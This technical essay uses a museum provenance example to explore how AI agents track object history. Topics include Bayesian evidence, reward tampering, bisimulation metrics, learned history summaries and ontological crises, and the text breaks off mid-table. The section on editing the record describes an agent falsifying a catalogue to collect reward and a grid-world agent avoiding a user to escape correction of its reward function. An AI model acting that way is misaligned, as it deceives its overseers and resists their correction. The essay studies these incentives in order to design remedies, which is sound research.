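When an agent takes over an old collection, it can't fill in the records by watching events. Each record has to start as a probability distribution over possible histories, which the agent updates as it finds evidence. For a sheet that is either original ($O$) or a copy ($C$), Bayes' rule for evidence $e$ is

$$\frac{P(O \mid e)}{P(C \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid O)}{P(e \mid C)} \times \frac{P(O)}{P(C)}.$$

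Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.6 that a sheet dated 1863 is original, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. A laboratory tests the ink. Say 95% of originals pass this test and 20% of copies also pass, because some forgers use old ink recipes. If the sheet passes, the odds rise by a factor of $0.95/0.20 = 4.75$ to about 7.1, and the probability becomes 0.88.

The museum then finds a bill of sale. If half of originals and a tenth of copies come with one, the odds rise by another factor of 5 and the probability becomes 0.97. But a forger careful enough to get the ink right may also forge the papers. If 40% of the copies that pass the ink test come with a bill of sale, the factor is only 1.25 and the probability becomes 0.90. So the agent needs to know how its pieces of evidence depend on each other as well as how reliable each one is.

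Missing provenance data is often weak evidence about whether an object is genuine. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip content credentials from files. If 90% of genuine photographs and 95% of fakes arrive without credentials, their absence lowers the odds that a photograph is genuine by only about 5%.

If a replica is perfect and no trace of its making survives anywhere, every possible observation is equally likely for an original and a copy. Then $P(e \mid O) = P(e \mid C)$ for every $e$, the factor is always 1, and the probability stays at 0.6 however many tests the agent runs. That probability still affects what the agent does. In the earlier fire example, the original was worth 100 and the other exhibit 30. At a probability of 0.6, the case has an expected value of 60, so the agent saves it. If the designer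 had set the prior to 0.2, the expected value would be 20 and the agent would save the other exhibit. No evidence could show which prior was better. A designer might estimate the prior from the share of forgeries in similar collections, but that share includes only forgeries that have been detected.

Records can also become less certain over time. If there is a 1% chance each month that someone secretly replaces the sheet with a copy, a 0.88 probability that the sheet is the original falls to 0.78 after a year without new evidence, which gives the agent a reason to pay for better locks.

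Uncertainty can also undo some of the savings from factoring. Suppose a cleaner takes A and C down in the dark and hangs them up again in an unknown order. Each sheet now has a 50% chance of being the original, but exactly one of them is. A model that stores these as two independent tags gives a 25% chance that both are originals and a 25% chance that neither is. An agent using this model would conclude that it might lose the original even if it saved both sheets from a fire. To avoid this mistake, the model has to store how the two tags depend on each other.

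### Editing the record

Suppose the reward depends on the museum's electronic catalogue, which the agent can edit. The agent can then hang up the replica, sell the original, list the replica as "original", and still receive the full reward.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish two forms of this problem. An agent can change the reward function itself, for example by editing the program so that replicas count as originals, or it can corrupt the information the function receives, as the agent with the catalogue does. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses "wireheading" for interference with how a reward is computed or observed, and argues that the remedy is to keep the reward signal out of the agent's control, because specifying the task better isn't enough. In the museum,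 this would mean having somebody else keep the catalogue, which helps until the agent finds a way to influence that person.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a remedy that doesn't depend on locking the agent out. He responds to an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own observations with any it likes. They argue that many kinds of agent would use it, including those that maximise an observed reward. Hibbard's agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of observations and actions. It then calculates utility from the model's internal states:

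$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

Here $z$ is a possible history of the internal states, and $u_q$ assigns a value to each combination of $h$ and $z$. Since $z$ is a whole history, $u_q$ can depend on an object's past.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent observes a bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the bit, and it can use a "delusion box" to fake its own reading of the bit. With unaltered readings, it can predict the bit correctly on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. If it always fakes the reading, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it does not use the box.

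The same approach removes the reward for forging the catalogue. If the agent hangs up C and then enters "original" beside it, both actions are in $h$. The model gives probability 1 to the histories in which C is in the case, and the utility is 0 whatever the catalogue contains. For a sheet of uncertain origin, the agent would know that it could have written the same entry beside an original or a copy, so the entry would multiply the odds by 1 and the probability would stay at 0.88.

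Hibbard offers two examples and no general proof. He also points out that a designer has to describe what the agent should value before the agent has learned its model, and that the description may not match anything in the model. For provenance, this is likely. Hibbard's agent chooses the model that maximises

$$P(h \mid q)\, 2^{-|q|},$$

where $|q|$ is the length of the model written as a program. A variable for "original or copy" that affects no observation makes the program longer without making $h$ any more probable. If it adds ten bits, the model scores 1,024 times lower than the same model without it, so the agent learns the merged state $m$ again. In Hibbard's other example, the agent does learn a variable that it never observes directly, but that variable determines a later observation. Model-based utility keeps the agent from fooling itself about a distinction in its model. It doesn't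 put the distinction there, so the designer has to supply the provenance variable and its update rules.

### Later work on tampering

An agent with the right utility function might still replace it with one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves that his agent won't if it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement under its current utility function, and if the environment can't read or alter its program. A real agent's program is stored on a physical computer, so the second condition may fail.

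Everitt and colleagues call a similar idea current-reward-function optimisation. At time $k$, the agent uses its present reward function $\Theta_k$ to judge all future states, instead of using whatever function $\Theta_t$ it will have at time $t$:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

Changing the function no longer raises the total directly, but it can still matter because the future function will guide the agent's later actions. The paper compares agents in a small grid world where the designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. Meeting the user corrects the error. An ordinary agent changes its own settings to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A second agent uses its present function and takes its own later behaviour into account, so it avoids the user to keep collecting rocks. A third agent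 also uses its present function but plans as if that function will guide all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

The third design looks best for a museum whose first definition of "original" is probably wrong, because curators can correct the definition. But Everitt and colleagues note that this kind of agent does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents. Their result for this design also assumes that the reward depends only on the state, so the state has to include the provenance records.

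Their paper also considers agents that treat the intended reward function as unknown and learn about it from what people tell them. Such an agent needs to know how probable each statement would be under each possible reward function. Within the model, it can't learn these probabilities from data because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to specify them. Provenance poses the same difficulty. To learn how often curators call a perfect replica "original", the agent would need cases in which it knew the truth. Detected forgeries provide some, but they may be a poor guide to forgeries that nobody could detect.

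Under their assumptions, Everitt and colleagues can remove the incentive for both forms of tampering by combining their methods. The designer would still have to specify the prior and the reliability of the evidence, and no test could correct them for a perfect replica. An agent with no incentive to falsify the catalogue may also have no incentive to keep it. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model needs no further observations. Similarly, the museum agent has no use for the catalogue once it has every record in its own memory. It will delete the catalogue if that saves a little on storage, unless its objective also includes people's ability to find out what they are looking at.

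## State abstraction that respects historical value

Provenance variables make a model bigger, and a designer usually wants to shrink it before planning. State abstraction does this by merging states that the agent can treat alike. If the test for merging compares only future observations, the original and the replica end up in one state again, as they did with predictive states. Comparing rewards as well can keep them apart, but only if the reward already depends on provenance when the states are merged.

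### Bisimulation and partition refinement

Bisimulation merges two states only if they earn equal rewards and have equal probabilities of reaching each merged class. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define it as the largest equivalence relation $\sim$ for which

$$s \sim s' \iff r_s^a = r_{s'}^a \ \text{ and } \ P_s^a(K) = P_{s'}^a(K) \ \text{ for every action } a \text{ and class } K,$$

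where $r_s^a$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ and $P_s^a(K)$ is the probability that the action leads to a state in $K$. The classes appear in their own definition, so an algorithm called partition refinement finds them step by step. It starts with every state in one class. It splits a class whenever two members earn different rewards or have different probabilities of reaching one of the current classes, and it stops when there is nothing left to split. The number of operations grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the cube of the number of states.

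Suppose the museum's sheet starts in the storeroom. Each morning there is a 50% chance that the staff put it on show, and once on show it stays there. The agent can only wait. The model has four states: $O_1$ and $C_1$ for the original and the copy in the storeroom, and $O_2$ and $C_2$ for the same sheets on show. The table shows the algorithm's results for two different rewards.

| Stage | Reward of 1 if any document is on show | Reward of 1 only if the original is on show |
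|---|---|---|
| Start | {$O_1, C_1, O_2, C_2$} | {$O_1, C_1, O_2, C_2$} |
| After comparing rewards | {$O_1, C_1$}, {$O_2, C_2$} | {$O_2$}, {$O_1, C_1, C_2$} |
| After comparing transitions | {$O_1, C_1$}, {$O_2, C_2$} | {$O_2$}, {$O_1$}, {$C_1, C_2$} |

If the reward depends only on what is visible, the original and the copy merge. If it depends on provenance, the first split separates the two sheets on show, and the next separates the two in the storeroom, because only $O_1$ can lead to $O_2$. The copy in the storeroom and the copy on show end up in one class, although they are visibly different, because neither can ever lead to a reward. A predictive state instead separates the storeroom from the display case and merges the original with the copy.

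Bisimulation therefore preserves provenance only if the reward depends on it. The model must also contain both $O$ and $C$, because bisimulation can't split a state that the model has already merged. If there is no reward, refinement never gets past its initial partition, which puts every state in one class. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn of the same collapse in neural networks. A network trained only to predict its own next abstract state can map every state to 0 and always be right.

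### Distances instead of exact matches

Exact bisimulation is unstable under small changes in rewards or transition probabilities. Suppose the museum has two equally valuable originals in storage, and each morning the staff bring out one with probability 0.500 and the other with probability 0.501. The two states aren't bisimilar, although their values are almost the same. The probabilities in a real model are estimates, so hardly any two states would match exactly. In an example from Ferns and colleagues, four states form a single class if one of them has zero reward, but can split into four classes if that reward is slightly positive.

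Their remedy is to replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it satisfies

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \big( c_R\,\Delta_a + c_T\,W_a \big).$$

Here $\Delta_a$ is the gap between the two states' rewards for action $a$, and $W_a$ is the Kantorovich distance between their probability distributions over next states. This is the lowest cost of rearranging one distribution into the other when moving a unit of probability between two states costs the distance $d$ between them. The constants $c_R$ and $c_T$ weight differences in reward against differences in transitions, and a natural choice is $c_R = 1-\gamma$ and $c_T = \gamma$. To compute $d$, start with a distance of zero everywhere and apply the formula repeatedly. In the limit, two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and if $c_T$ is at least $\gamma$, then

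$$c_R\,|V^*(s) - V^*(s')| \le d(s,s'),$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable return.

The original and the copy on show give rewards of 1 and 0 forever, so the formula gives $d = (1-\gamma) + \gamma d$, and $d = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ their values are 100 and 0, and $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, so the bound is exact here. But the computation converges slowly. After $n$ rounds the distance is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is just under 0.1 after ten rounds and takes 459 rounds to come within 0.01 of 1. A designer who stopped after ten rounds and merged all states closer than 0.1 would merge the original and the copy, even though they are as far apart as two states can be.

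Each round also takes a lot of computation. In *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2006), the exact method took 1,024 seconds for a coffee-fetching robot with 64 states and a discount of 0.9, and it failed to finish on a grid with 100 states. Estimating the transitions from ten samples for each state and action gave almost the same quality and finished on the larger grids. Simpler distances were much faster to compute but merged the wrong states more often.

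*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) extends the bounds to undiscounted total and average rewards, which may suit a museum that doesn't want next century's visitors to count for less than today's. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) proves that a distance computed from rewards the agent predicts still bounds differences in value if the predictions are right on average in every state. If the predictor gives ½ for both the original and the copy, this assumption fails, and the distance can be 0 while the values differ by 100.

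### How a small weight on provenance disappears

To shrink a model with the metric, a designer picks a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and some seed states, then merges each seed with the states within $\varepsilon$ of it. Suppose the museum's reward is 0.98 for having a legible document on show, plus 0.02 if it is the original. The two sheets are now at distance

$$d(O,C) = \frac{(1-\gamma)\times 0.02}{1-\gamma} = 0.02.$$

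With a tolerance of 0.05, the states for the original and the copy merge. The original has a value of 100 and the copy 98, but the merged state gives the average reward, 0.99 per step, and has a value of 99. An agent that plans with this model will again swap the sheets for a gain of 0.01, although the swap loses 2 in value.

The guarantee on the merged model gives no warning of this. Ferns and colleagues show that the value of a cluster differs from the value of any state in it by at most

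$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{c_R(1-\gamma)} = \frac{0.1}{0.01 \times 0.01} = 1{,}000,$$

but no value in this example can exceed 100. To guarantee an error of at most 1, the designer would need a tolerance of 0.00005. A tighter bound, which uses average distances within clusters, gives 100 here and is just as uninformative. In their own test on a 5 × 5 grid, the bounds followed the shape of the actual error but became looser as the discount rate rose.

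The same thing can happen when provenance is all the museum cares about. If the reward is the share of 100 documents that are original, a fully original collection and one with five replicas are at distance 0.05. They can therefore share a cluster, and the agent's model then doesn't count the loss of five originals. Scaling the rewards causes a similar problem. If the museum adds a penalty of 999 for a serious fire, the range of rewards grows from 1 to 1,000, and scaling shrinks the distance between an original and its copy from 1 to 0.001. That distance is now below the tolerance, even though nobody decided that the document matters less.

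The unscaled form of the metric in *Methods for Computing State Similarity* avoids the scaling problem by setting $c_R$ to 1, which measures distance in units of value. With a provenance bonus of 0.02, the two sheets are at distance 2, so a tolerance of 0.5 keeps them separate. If even a very small weight should count, it is safer to give each provenance record its own class at the start and let the metric merge states only within those classes. This makes the model larger, but states with different provenance records stay separate whatever the tolerance.

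A tolerance can also change during learning. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, bounds the total error in value by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big[\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}\big].$$

Learning error remains until the simplified problem is solved, and abstraction error comes from the simplification itself. The method starts with a coarse model and refines it once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error. On three small benchmarks, exact bisimulation couldn't merge any states. The adaptive method reached optimal performance while retaining the equivalent of 32%, 16% and 13% of the state-action pairs, by an information measure.

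The savings are impressive, but a museum would have to be careful about when the agent starts to act, because a coarse model may merge the original and the copy. If the agent swaps the sheets and burns the original before the model is refined, later refinement will separate the two states but won't bring the document back. Rosas also minimises average distortion, which weights each state and action by how often it occurs in a chosen sample. If only one state in a thousand follows a swap, merging the two sheets adds very little to the average, however much the original is worth. The paper gives conditions under which the average still limits the worst case, and a designer who cares about provenance would need to check them.

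### What a summary of the past has to predict

An agent that learns from experience often has a history rather than a list of states to merge, and an encoder turns that history into a summary $z = \phi(h)$. *Bridging State and History Representations*, by Tianwei Ni and colleagues, compares the conditions that different methods impose on this summary. The table adds the predictive state and applies each condition to the museum example, with a reward that depends on provenance.

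| Type of summary | What it must determine | Original and replica |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive state | Probabilities of future observations | Merged |
| Observation-predictive | Probabilities of the next observation, and expected reward | Separate |
| Self-predictive | Probabilities of the next summary, and expected reward | Separate |
| Value-preserving | The best return available after each action | Separate if these returns differ |

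An observation-predictive summary must also be recurrent, meaning the agent can compute the next summary from the current one, the action and the new observation. Ni and colleagues show that every observation-predictive summary is self-predictive and every self-predictive one preserves values, but that neither statement holds in reverse. Self-predictive summaries correspond to bisimulation when the input is a state, and control theorists call them information states when the input is a history.

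Preserving values is a weaker condition than predicting rewards. Suppose one document will earn 1 today and nothing afterwards, and another will earn nothing today and $1/0.99$ tomorrow. Discounted at 0.99, each is worth 1, so a value-preserving summary may merge them even though it then can't predict today's reward. Ni and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the summary also predicts its own successor. The reward is then

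$$R(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big],$$

where $Q$ is the best return after each action. For the original, this gives $100 - 0.99 \times 100 = 1$. An agent can therefore learn such a summary without a separate model of the reward. But it still needs rewards to learn $Q$, and if those rewards ignore provenance, so will the summary.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, call an abstract process homomorphic if each abstract state's reward and transitions are the right weighted averages over the original states. They prove that its values are then weighted averages of the original values. If the museum merges $O$ and $C$ with equal weights, and the agent can only wait, the merged state satisfies this condition and is worth 50. That is the correct value if the museum tossed a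 coin to decide whether to swap, but preserving value in this sense doesn't help an agent decide which of two sheets to carry out of a fire.

*Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) credits Subramanian and colleagues with proving that a recurrent summary is enough for optimal control if it predicts the reward and the next observation exactly. Designers rarely get an exact summary, so they allow some error by using an approximate information state, which predicts the reward and the next summary to within a tolerance. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) defines this approximate version for problems without probabilities. The definition compares the set of costs and next summaries that are possible given the full memory with the set that is possible given only the summary. Every member of each set must be within $\varepsilon$ of some member of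 the other.

In the museum example, the only possible provenance bonus after "keep" is 0.02, but given the merged state it could be 0 or 0.02. This gap of 0.02 is within a tolerance of 0.05, so the merged state qualifies. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that the resulting strategy has a bounded loss. However, at a discount of 0.99, errors of 0.05 per step can add up to 5, which is more than the 2 that provenance contributes in total.

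A summary can also be narrower than any of these. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate whether the agent will satisfy a formal specification, such as a temporal-logic condition. If the predictor is good and the training data are informative, its features and the current state are enough for an optimal policy. The features can have far fewer dimensions than a predictive state because they don't need to predict every observation. For "never swapped so far", one number would be enough. The same features would probably be useless for a condition nobody considered during training.

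### Experiments with learned summaries

Ni and colleagues tested three of the conditions using the same learning algorithm, so that differences in performance would come from the summaries. On simulated walking and running robots, agents with self-predictive summaries learned much faster than agents with value-only ones in every task except the most complex, a humanoid. The researchers then added between 16 and 256 irrelevant random numbers to each observation. Performance fell much faster for agents that had to predict the observations than for self-predictive agents. Value-only agents did worst, although they did not need to predict the noise.

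The order changed on 20 small grid tasks where the agent sees only part of the grid and gets a reward only on success. Predicting observations worked best, predicting the next summary came second, and value-only learning came last. These grids have clean, predictable observations, so predicting them helps the agent learn before it has seen many rewards. Ni and colleagues therefore recommend self-predictive summaries for noisy tasks and observation-predictive ones where rewards are rare.

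That advice is hard to follow for provenance, because a reward for it can be rare and the observations may contain no trace of it. If one training history in a thousand includes a swap, and the reward is 1 for an original and 0 for a copy, a network that always predicts 0.999 has an average squared error of only about 0.001, even though it has learned nothing about swaps. The experiments measured how quickly agents learned and how well they performed, so they don't show whether a network would learn such a distinction. A designer could include more histories with swaps in the training data, or test the trained summary on pairs of histories that differ only in provenance.

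### When the values come after the compression

All these guarantees assume that the designer knows the reward before compressing the model, but a museum may not. Suppose it builds a compact model in 2026 that records only whether each document is original. In 2030 the curators decide that documents once owned by a particular school matter too. The compact model has merged those documents with the rest, so no reward defined on its states can distinguish them.

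A designer can keep the raw history in a log and plan with a separate, compact state. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) notes that using the complete past as the state gives no tractable way to plan in general. Logging one 100-byte event a week for each of 1,000 objects takes about 520 megabytes over a century. Raw video would take far more, so the designer still has to choose what to log.

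Another option is to compress for a family of possible rewards, merging two histories only if they can be merged under every reward in the family. The number of classes can then grow quickly. Suppose each document has $k$ independent yes-or-no facts in its past, such as whether a certain school owned it or whether anyone repainted it, and each fact affects at least one candidate reward. Each visible state then has $2^k$ classes. The table compares this with the number of weights needed if each fact adds a fixed amount to the reward, or if pairs of facts can also have a joint effect.

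| Facts ($k$) | Classes | Weights for single facts | Weights for single facts and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 56 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 211 |
| 40 | about $10^{12}$ | 41 | 821 |

Storing a document's class is cheap, but the agent may have to learn a value for every class.

Research on zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains before anyone specifies its reward, runs into the same growth. Its methods usually learn features $\psi(s)$ of each state. *TD-JEPA* (2025) sets out why this helps. If the later reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s) = \psi(s)^\top z$, then

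$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\psi(s_{t+1})\Big]^{\top} z,$$

so the agent can learn the expected sum of features in advance and fill in the weights $z$ afterwards. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small number of states labelled with rewards is enough to estimate the weights by linear regression. In one set of simulated control tasks, policies from a related method were about 80% as good as those from ordinary reinforcement learning trained on each task.

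This works only for rewards that the features can express. Suppose the features record separately whether a document is signed and whether it is unrepaired, and the curators later decide that a document is worth 1 if it has both properties and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear fit gives a document with both properties ¾, a document with one of them ¼, and a document with neither −¼. An agent using these values would save four documents with one property each (1 in total) rather than one document with both (¾), even though the curators consider the four worthless.

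In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove a limit on forward-backward representation learning, a prominent method that approximates the successor measure. This measure gives the discounted probability of reaching each future state-action pair from each current one. To cover every possible reward, the representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With fewer, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the estimated values.

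In the museum example, these errors come from shrinking the representation. An original stays an original and a copy stays a copy, so their successor measures are completely different, and a full-size representation separates them without any reward. If a smaller one treats them as the same average state, a reward of $R$ per step for the original produces an error of $50R$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, which grows without limit as $R$ does. With 20 permanent facts about each document, a full-size representation needs more than a million dimensions even if waiting is the only action. Zheng and colleagues also propose a simpler version of the method that trains more stably and performed 24% better on average across ten control tasks, but it still can't represent every reward with a small representation.

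A designer can instead choose which rewards to prepare for. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes training that uses no rewards from training on a set of made-up ones. The museum could train on rewards for unrepaired originals, for documents from each known owner, and so on. *Descriptive History Representations* (2025) presents a method that learns summaries of histories by answering questions about them. The museum's questions could include "Who owned this before 1900?" Either way, the summary is likely to retain the facts that the designer's list depends on, but it isn't guaranteed to retain any others.

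An abstraction can preserve some history without such a list by separating states that have different causes. Allen and colleagues train an abstraction partly to predict which action led from one state to the next. If the state after the agent's choice is $O$, the action was "keep", and if it is $C$, the action was "swap". Merging the states would make both actions equally likely, so this training favours keeping them apart even without a reward. A related criterion, kinematic inseparability, merges two states only if they have the same possible causes, with the same probabilities, and the same effects. However, Allen and colleagues assume that each observation identifies the underlying state, which is false when a perfect replica hangs in the case, so the agent's input would have to include a record of the swap. Their action-based training also provides no signal if a cleaner made the exchange,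 because none of the agent's actions could explain it.

If the museum has stored its raw log, it can also wait until the curators have decided and then have the agent learn a new abstraction from the old data. Someone writes the new reward as a function of the logged histories, or labels enough histories for the agent to learn the reward, and the agent repeats the compression. If the reward depends on 20 facts that each contribute separately, 21 well-chosen labels could be enough, but if every combination of facts might matter, the agent could need more than a million.

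Meanwhile, the agent acts on its old summary. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) goes further and optimises the summary for a language-model agent whose policy stays fixed, so the summary need not keep facts that the policy ignores. In the museum, an agent that treats two documents as interchangeable might discard one in 2028 to save space. Relearning in 2030 could reveal that the discarded document was the only one the school had owned. To limit this risk, the designer could forbid irreversible actions, such as disposal, whenever the log distinguishes two objects that the compact state treats as the same.

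## When a better theory removes the object being tracked

A provenance record needs an object to belong to. The records for sheets A and C worked because the agent's model contained two sheets, each of which stayed the same sheet from day to day. An agent that keeps learning may replace that model with one that predicts better and contains no such objects. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent's goal refers to states or things in its old ontology and may not be well defined in the new one. He imagines an agent with a classical physics model that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which the model defines by the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum model, which may not include them at all.

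The post *ontological crisis in humans* describes a robot that collects spare change and whose utility function takes a list of household objects as input. When a prankster replaces its world model with particle physics, the function gets the wrong kind of input and the robot crashes. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that people seem to cope better. Everything humans value exists only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs, so people can keep their values when their knowledge of the lower level changes radically. In a footnote, they add that they would also like to say what happens when the high level changes.

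Provenance can fail at either level. Quantum theory removes the labels that would identify an atom as "the same atom" later. The high-level model fails when an object turns into two equal successors, even without new physics.

### Particles without labels

On one simple theory of originality, the original sheet is the one that still consists of the atoms the signer touched. This assumes that each atom has an identity beyond its properties. The way physicists count arrangements of particles casts doubt on that.

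Two particles of the same kind can each be in either of two boxes, where each box stands for one possible state of a particle. In classical physics there are two ways to have one particle in each box, because either particle can be in the left box. In quantum physics, exchanging the particles doesn't produce a new arrangement. That leaves three arrangements in total for bosons, such as photons, and one for fermions, such as electrons, because two fermions can't share a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) gives these counts, and the last column follows if all the arrangements in a row are equally likely.

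| | Both left | Both right | One in each | Chance of one in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical particles | 1 | 1 | 2 | ½ |
| Bosons | 1 | 1 | 1 | ⅓ |
| Fermions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No observation, at any time, can distinguish a state from the one that results from permuting its identical particles. The physicist Hermann Weyl wrote that one cannot demand an alibi of an electron. The post *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms* considers two helium-4 atoms in a balloon that trade places without crossing the space between them. The objection from quantum theory is that the trade gives exactly the same configuration, so there is no event to imagine.

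Suppose that sheets A and C match down to their quantum states, with A in the case and C in the storeroom. Exchanging every particle of A with its counterpart in C gives the same physical state, so "A in the case" and "C in the case" are two names for one present state of the world, rather than two states that the sensors can't tell apart. This exchange is a mathematical permutation, which *The Gibbs Paradox and the Distinguishability of Identical Particles* (2010) distinguishes from an exchange that somebody physically carries out. A cleaner who swaps the sheets also warms the air and wears the floor, and those changes leave the world in a different state.

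According to the Received View, which is disputed, such particles are not individuals. *Understanding Permutation Symmetry* traces this view to the 1920s, when Max Born and Werner Heisenberg concluded from the new statistics that particles lose their individuality. *A Realist Approach to Quantum Individuality* (2025) describes a later version, in which Krause and others use a set theory where two things can be indistinguishable without being identical.

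The counts have another possible explanation. The permitted quantum states are either symmetric or antisymmetric, and a system that starts in one type never leaves it. The particles may therefore be individuals that have fewer arrangements available to them. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen goes further and distinguishes each boson by its history, though he regards that history as "empirically superfluous", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. That puts a boson's past in the same position as the museum swap.

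A third camp holds that particles are not fundamental but are distinguishable once they exist. Dieks (2023), in *Quantum Individuality*, says that quantum particles emerge from a world not made of particles and then have identities that ordinary mathematics can handle. An experimenter can surely tell an electron in a cloud chamber from one in the Andromeda galaxy.

Goyal (2026), in *Identical Quantum Particles as Potential Parts*, explains when such identities hold and when they fail. An ideal observer could follow two identical classical balls through a collision. Following two electrons that closely would disturb the collision, so nobody can say afterwards which is which. Goyal therefore starts from detections, or flashes, instead of particles. Suppose a detector registers two flashes and, later, two more. Either the particles behind them kept to their own paths or they traded. Quantum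 theory gives each possibility an amplitude, a complex number whose squared size is a probability, and for identical particles the amplitudes combine into

$$\alpha = \alpha_{12} \pm \alpha_{21},$$

with a plus for bosons and a minus for fermions. If the particles sit in separate traps, $\alpha_{21}$ is practically zero and each one keeps its identity. In a helium atom both terms matter. Goyal takes an example from the philosopher E. J. Lowe: a helium ion captures electron $a$ and later releases electron $b$, and there is no fact of the matter as to whether $a$ is $b$.

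Goyal suggests that the two amplitudes also measure how much identity survives. By that measure, most of a dry sheet of paper should keep its identity well, because its atomic nuclei barely move and are very unlikely to trade places. The electrons in its chemical bonds should keep theirs less well. So "the same atoms" does mean something for a sheet in a display case, but only because of the paths the atoms have followed. The theory was meant to explain the sheet's history by the identity of its atoms, but that identity depends on the atoms' own history.

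### Patterns and causal processes

A natural reply is that people who queue to see the document don't care about its individual carbon atoms. On this view, provenance belongs to patterns and causal processes, which still exist when our theory of particle physics changes.

Patterns can't distinguish the original from a perfect replica, since both have the same pattern. The remaining option is to track causal processes. The signer's pen put ink on a sheet, the sheet lay in a drawer, and each stage of the sheet produced the next. This account doesn't require electrons to have labels. But the replica's causal history also leads back to the signing, since Cleo photographed A and made C from the photographs. A rule has to specify which causal chains count, and the obvious proposal is that most of each stage's material must carry over to the next. That rule depends on matter again, though at a scale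 where tracking it is possible.

Labukt (2025), in *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*, shows how hard it is to say how much of a thing's material can change, and how fast, before the original is lost. He writes about self-interest, not relics, and argues that people have no self-interested reason to care about a replica of themselves. In one case, a machine scans a sleeping person, destroys the body and builds an exact copy in the same bed within a tenth of a second. In another, a machine replaces the body's molecules one by one in the same amount of time. Peter Unger thinks the second procedure preserves everything that matters and the first preserves nothing that matters. Labukt doubts this because intermediate cases connect the two. For example, a machine could replace 99.9% of the body in one piece and the rest in another. Unger must hold that survival stops at some piece size, and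 Labukt finds it implausible that any single step in size could matter so much. He concludes that even ordinary metabolism may weaken a person's reasons to care about the future.

Derek Parfit took the opposite view, that replacing all of a person's matter at once makes no difference to self-interest as long as the psychology continues. A relic has no psychology, so the argument for matter seems stronger there. Valuing a relic for its matter also changes what the record must contain. If a restorer replaces a random 1% of a sheet's fibres every year, about 37% of the original remains after a century. Under a rule with a cut-off, the sheet loses all its value in the year when a few more replaced fibres take it past the limit. A rule that reduces the value gradually avoids this sudden loss, but the record then needs a number instead of just the word "repaired".

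### Two equal successors

Even if a rule for causal processes settles which changes an object can survive, two later objects may satisfy it equally well. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that his body is fatally injured and surgeons transplant half of his brain into each of his two brothers, whose own brains no longer work. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life.

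If only one transplant had worked, Parfit would apparently have survived it. But both worked, and neither resulting person has a better claim to be him. He can't be both, because they are two people who might live on different continents and never meet. Parfit concludes that he is neither of them, but that his relation to each contains everything worth having in ordinary survival, because the success of the second transplant can't make the first a failure. He therefore argues that identity is not what matters.

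The Ship of Theseus raises a related problem, in which two objects have unequal claims to be the original. The Athenians replaced the ship's planks one at a time as they rotted. Thomas Hobbes added a man who collects the old planks and reassembles them, which leaves a repaired ship that has been in the harbour throughout and a rebuilt ship made of the original timber. The museum's ordinary update rules would assign the existing record to the repaired ship without anyone noticing that a choice had been made, because each new plank counts as a repair. The rebuilt ship would get a new record when it is finished, even though it is the one with the deck on which Theseus stood, which some visitors want to see.

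### Four rules for a divided relic

For a case with equal claims, suppose the museum owns a plain sash that the signer wore, worth 100. Somebody cuts it in half, and a restorer completes each half with matching new cloth. There are now two full-length sashes, $L$ and $R$, each half old. The table gives the value of each sash under four rules for the record, and the value of $L$ if $R$ later burns.

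| Rule | $L$ | $R$ | Total after the cut | $L$ after $R$ burns |
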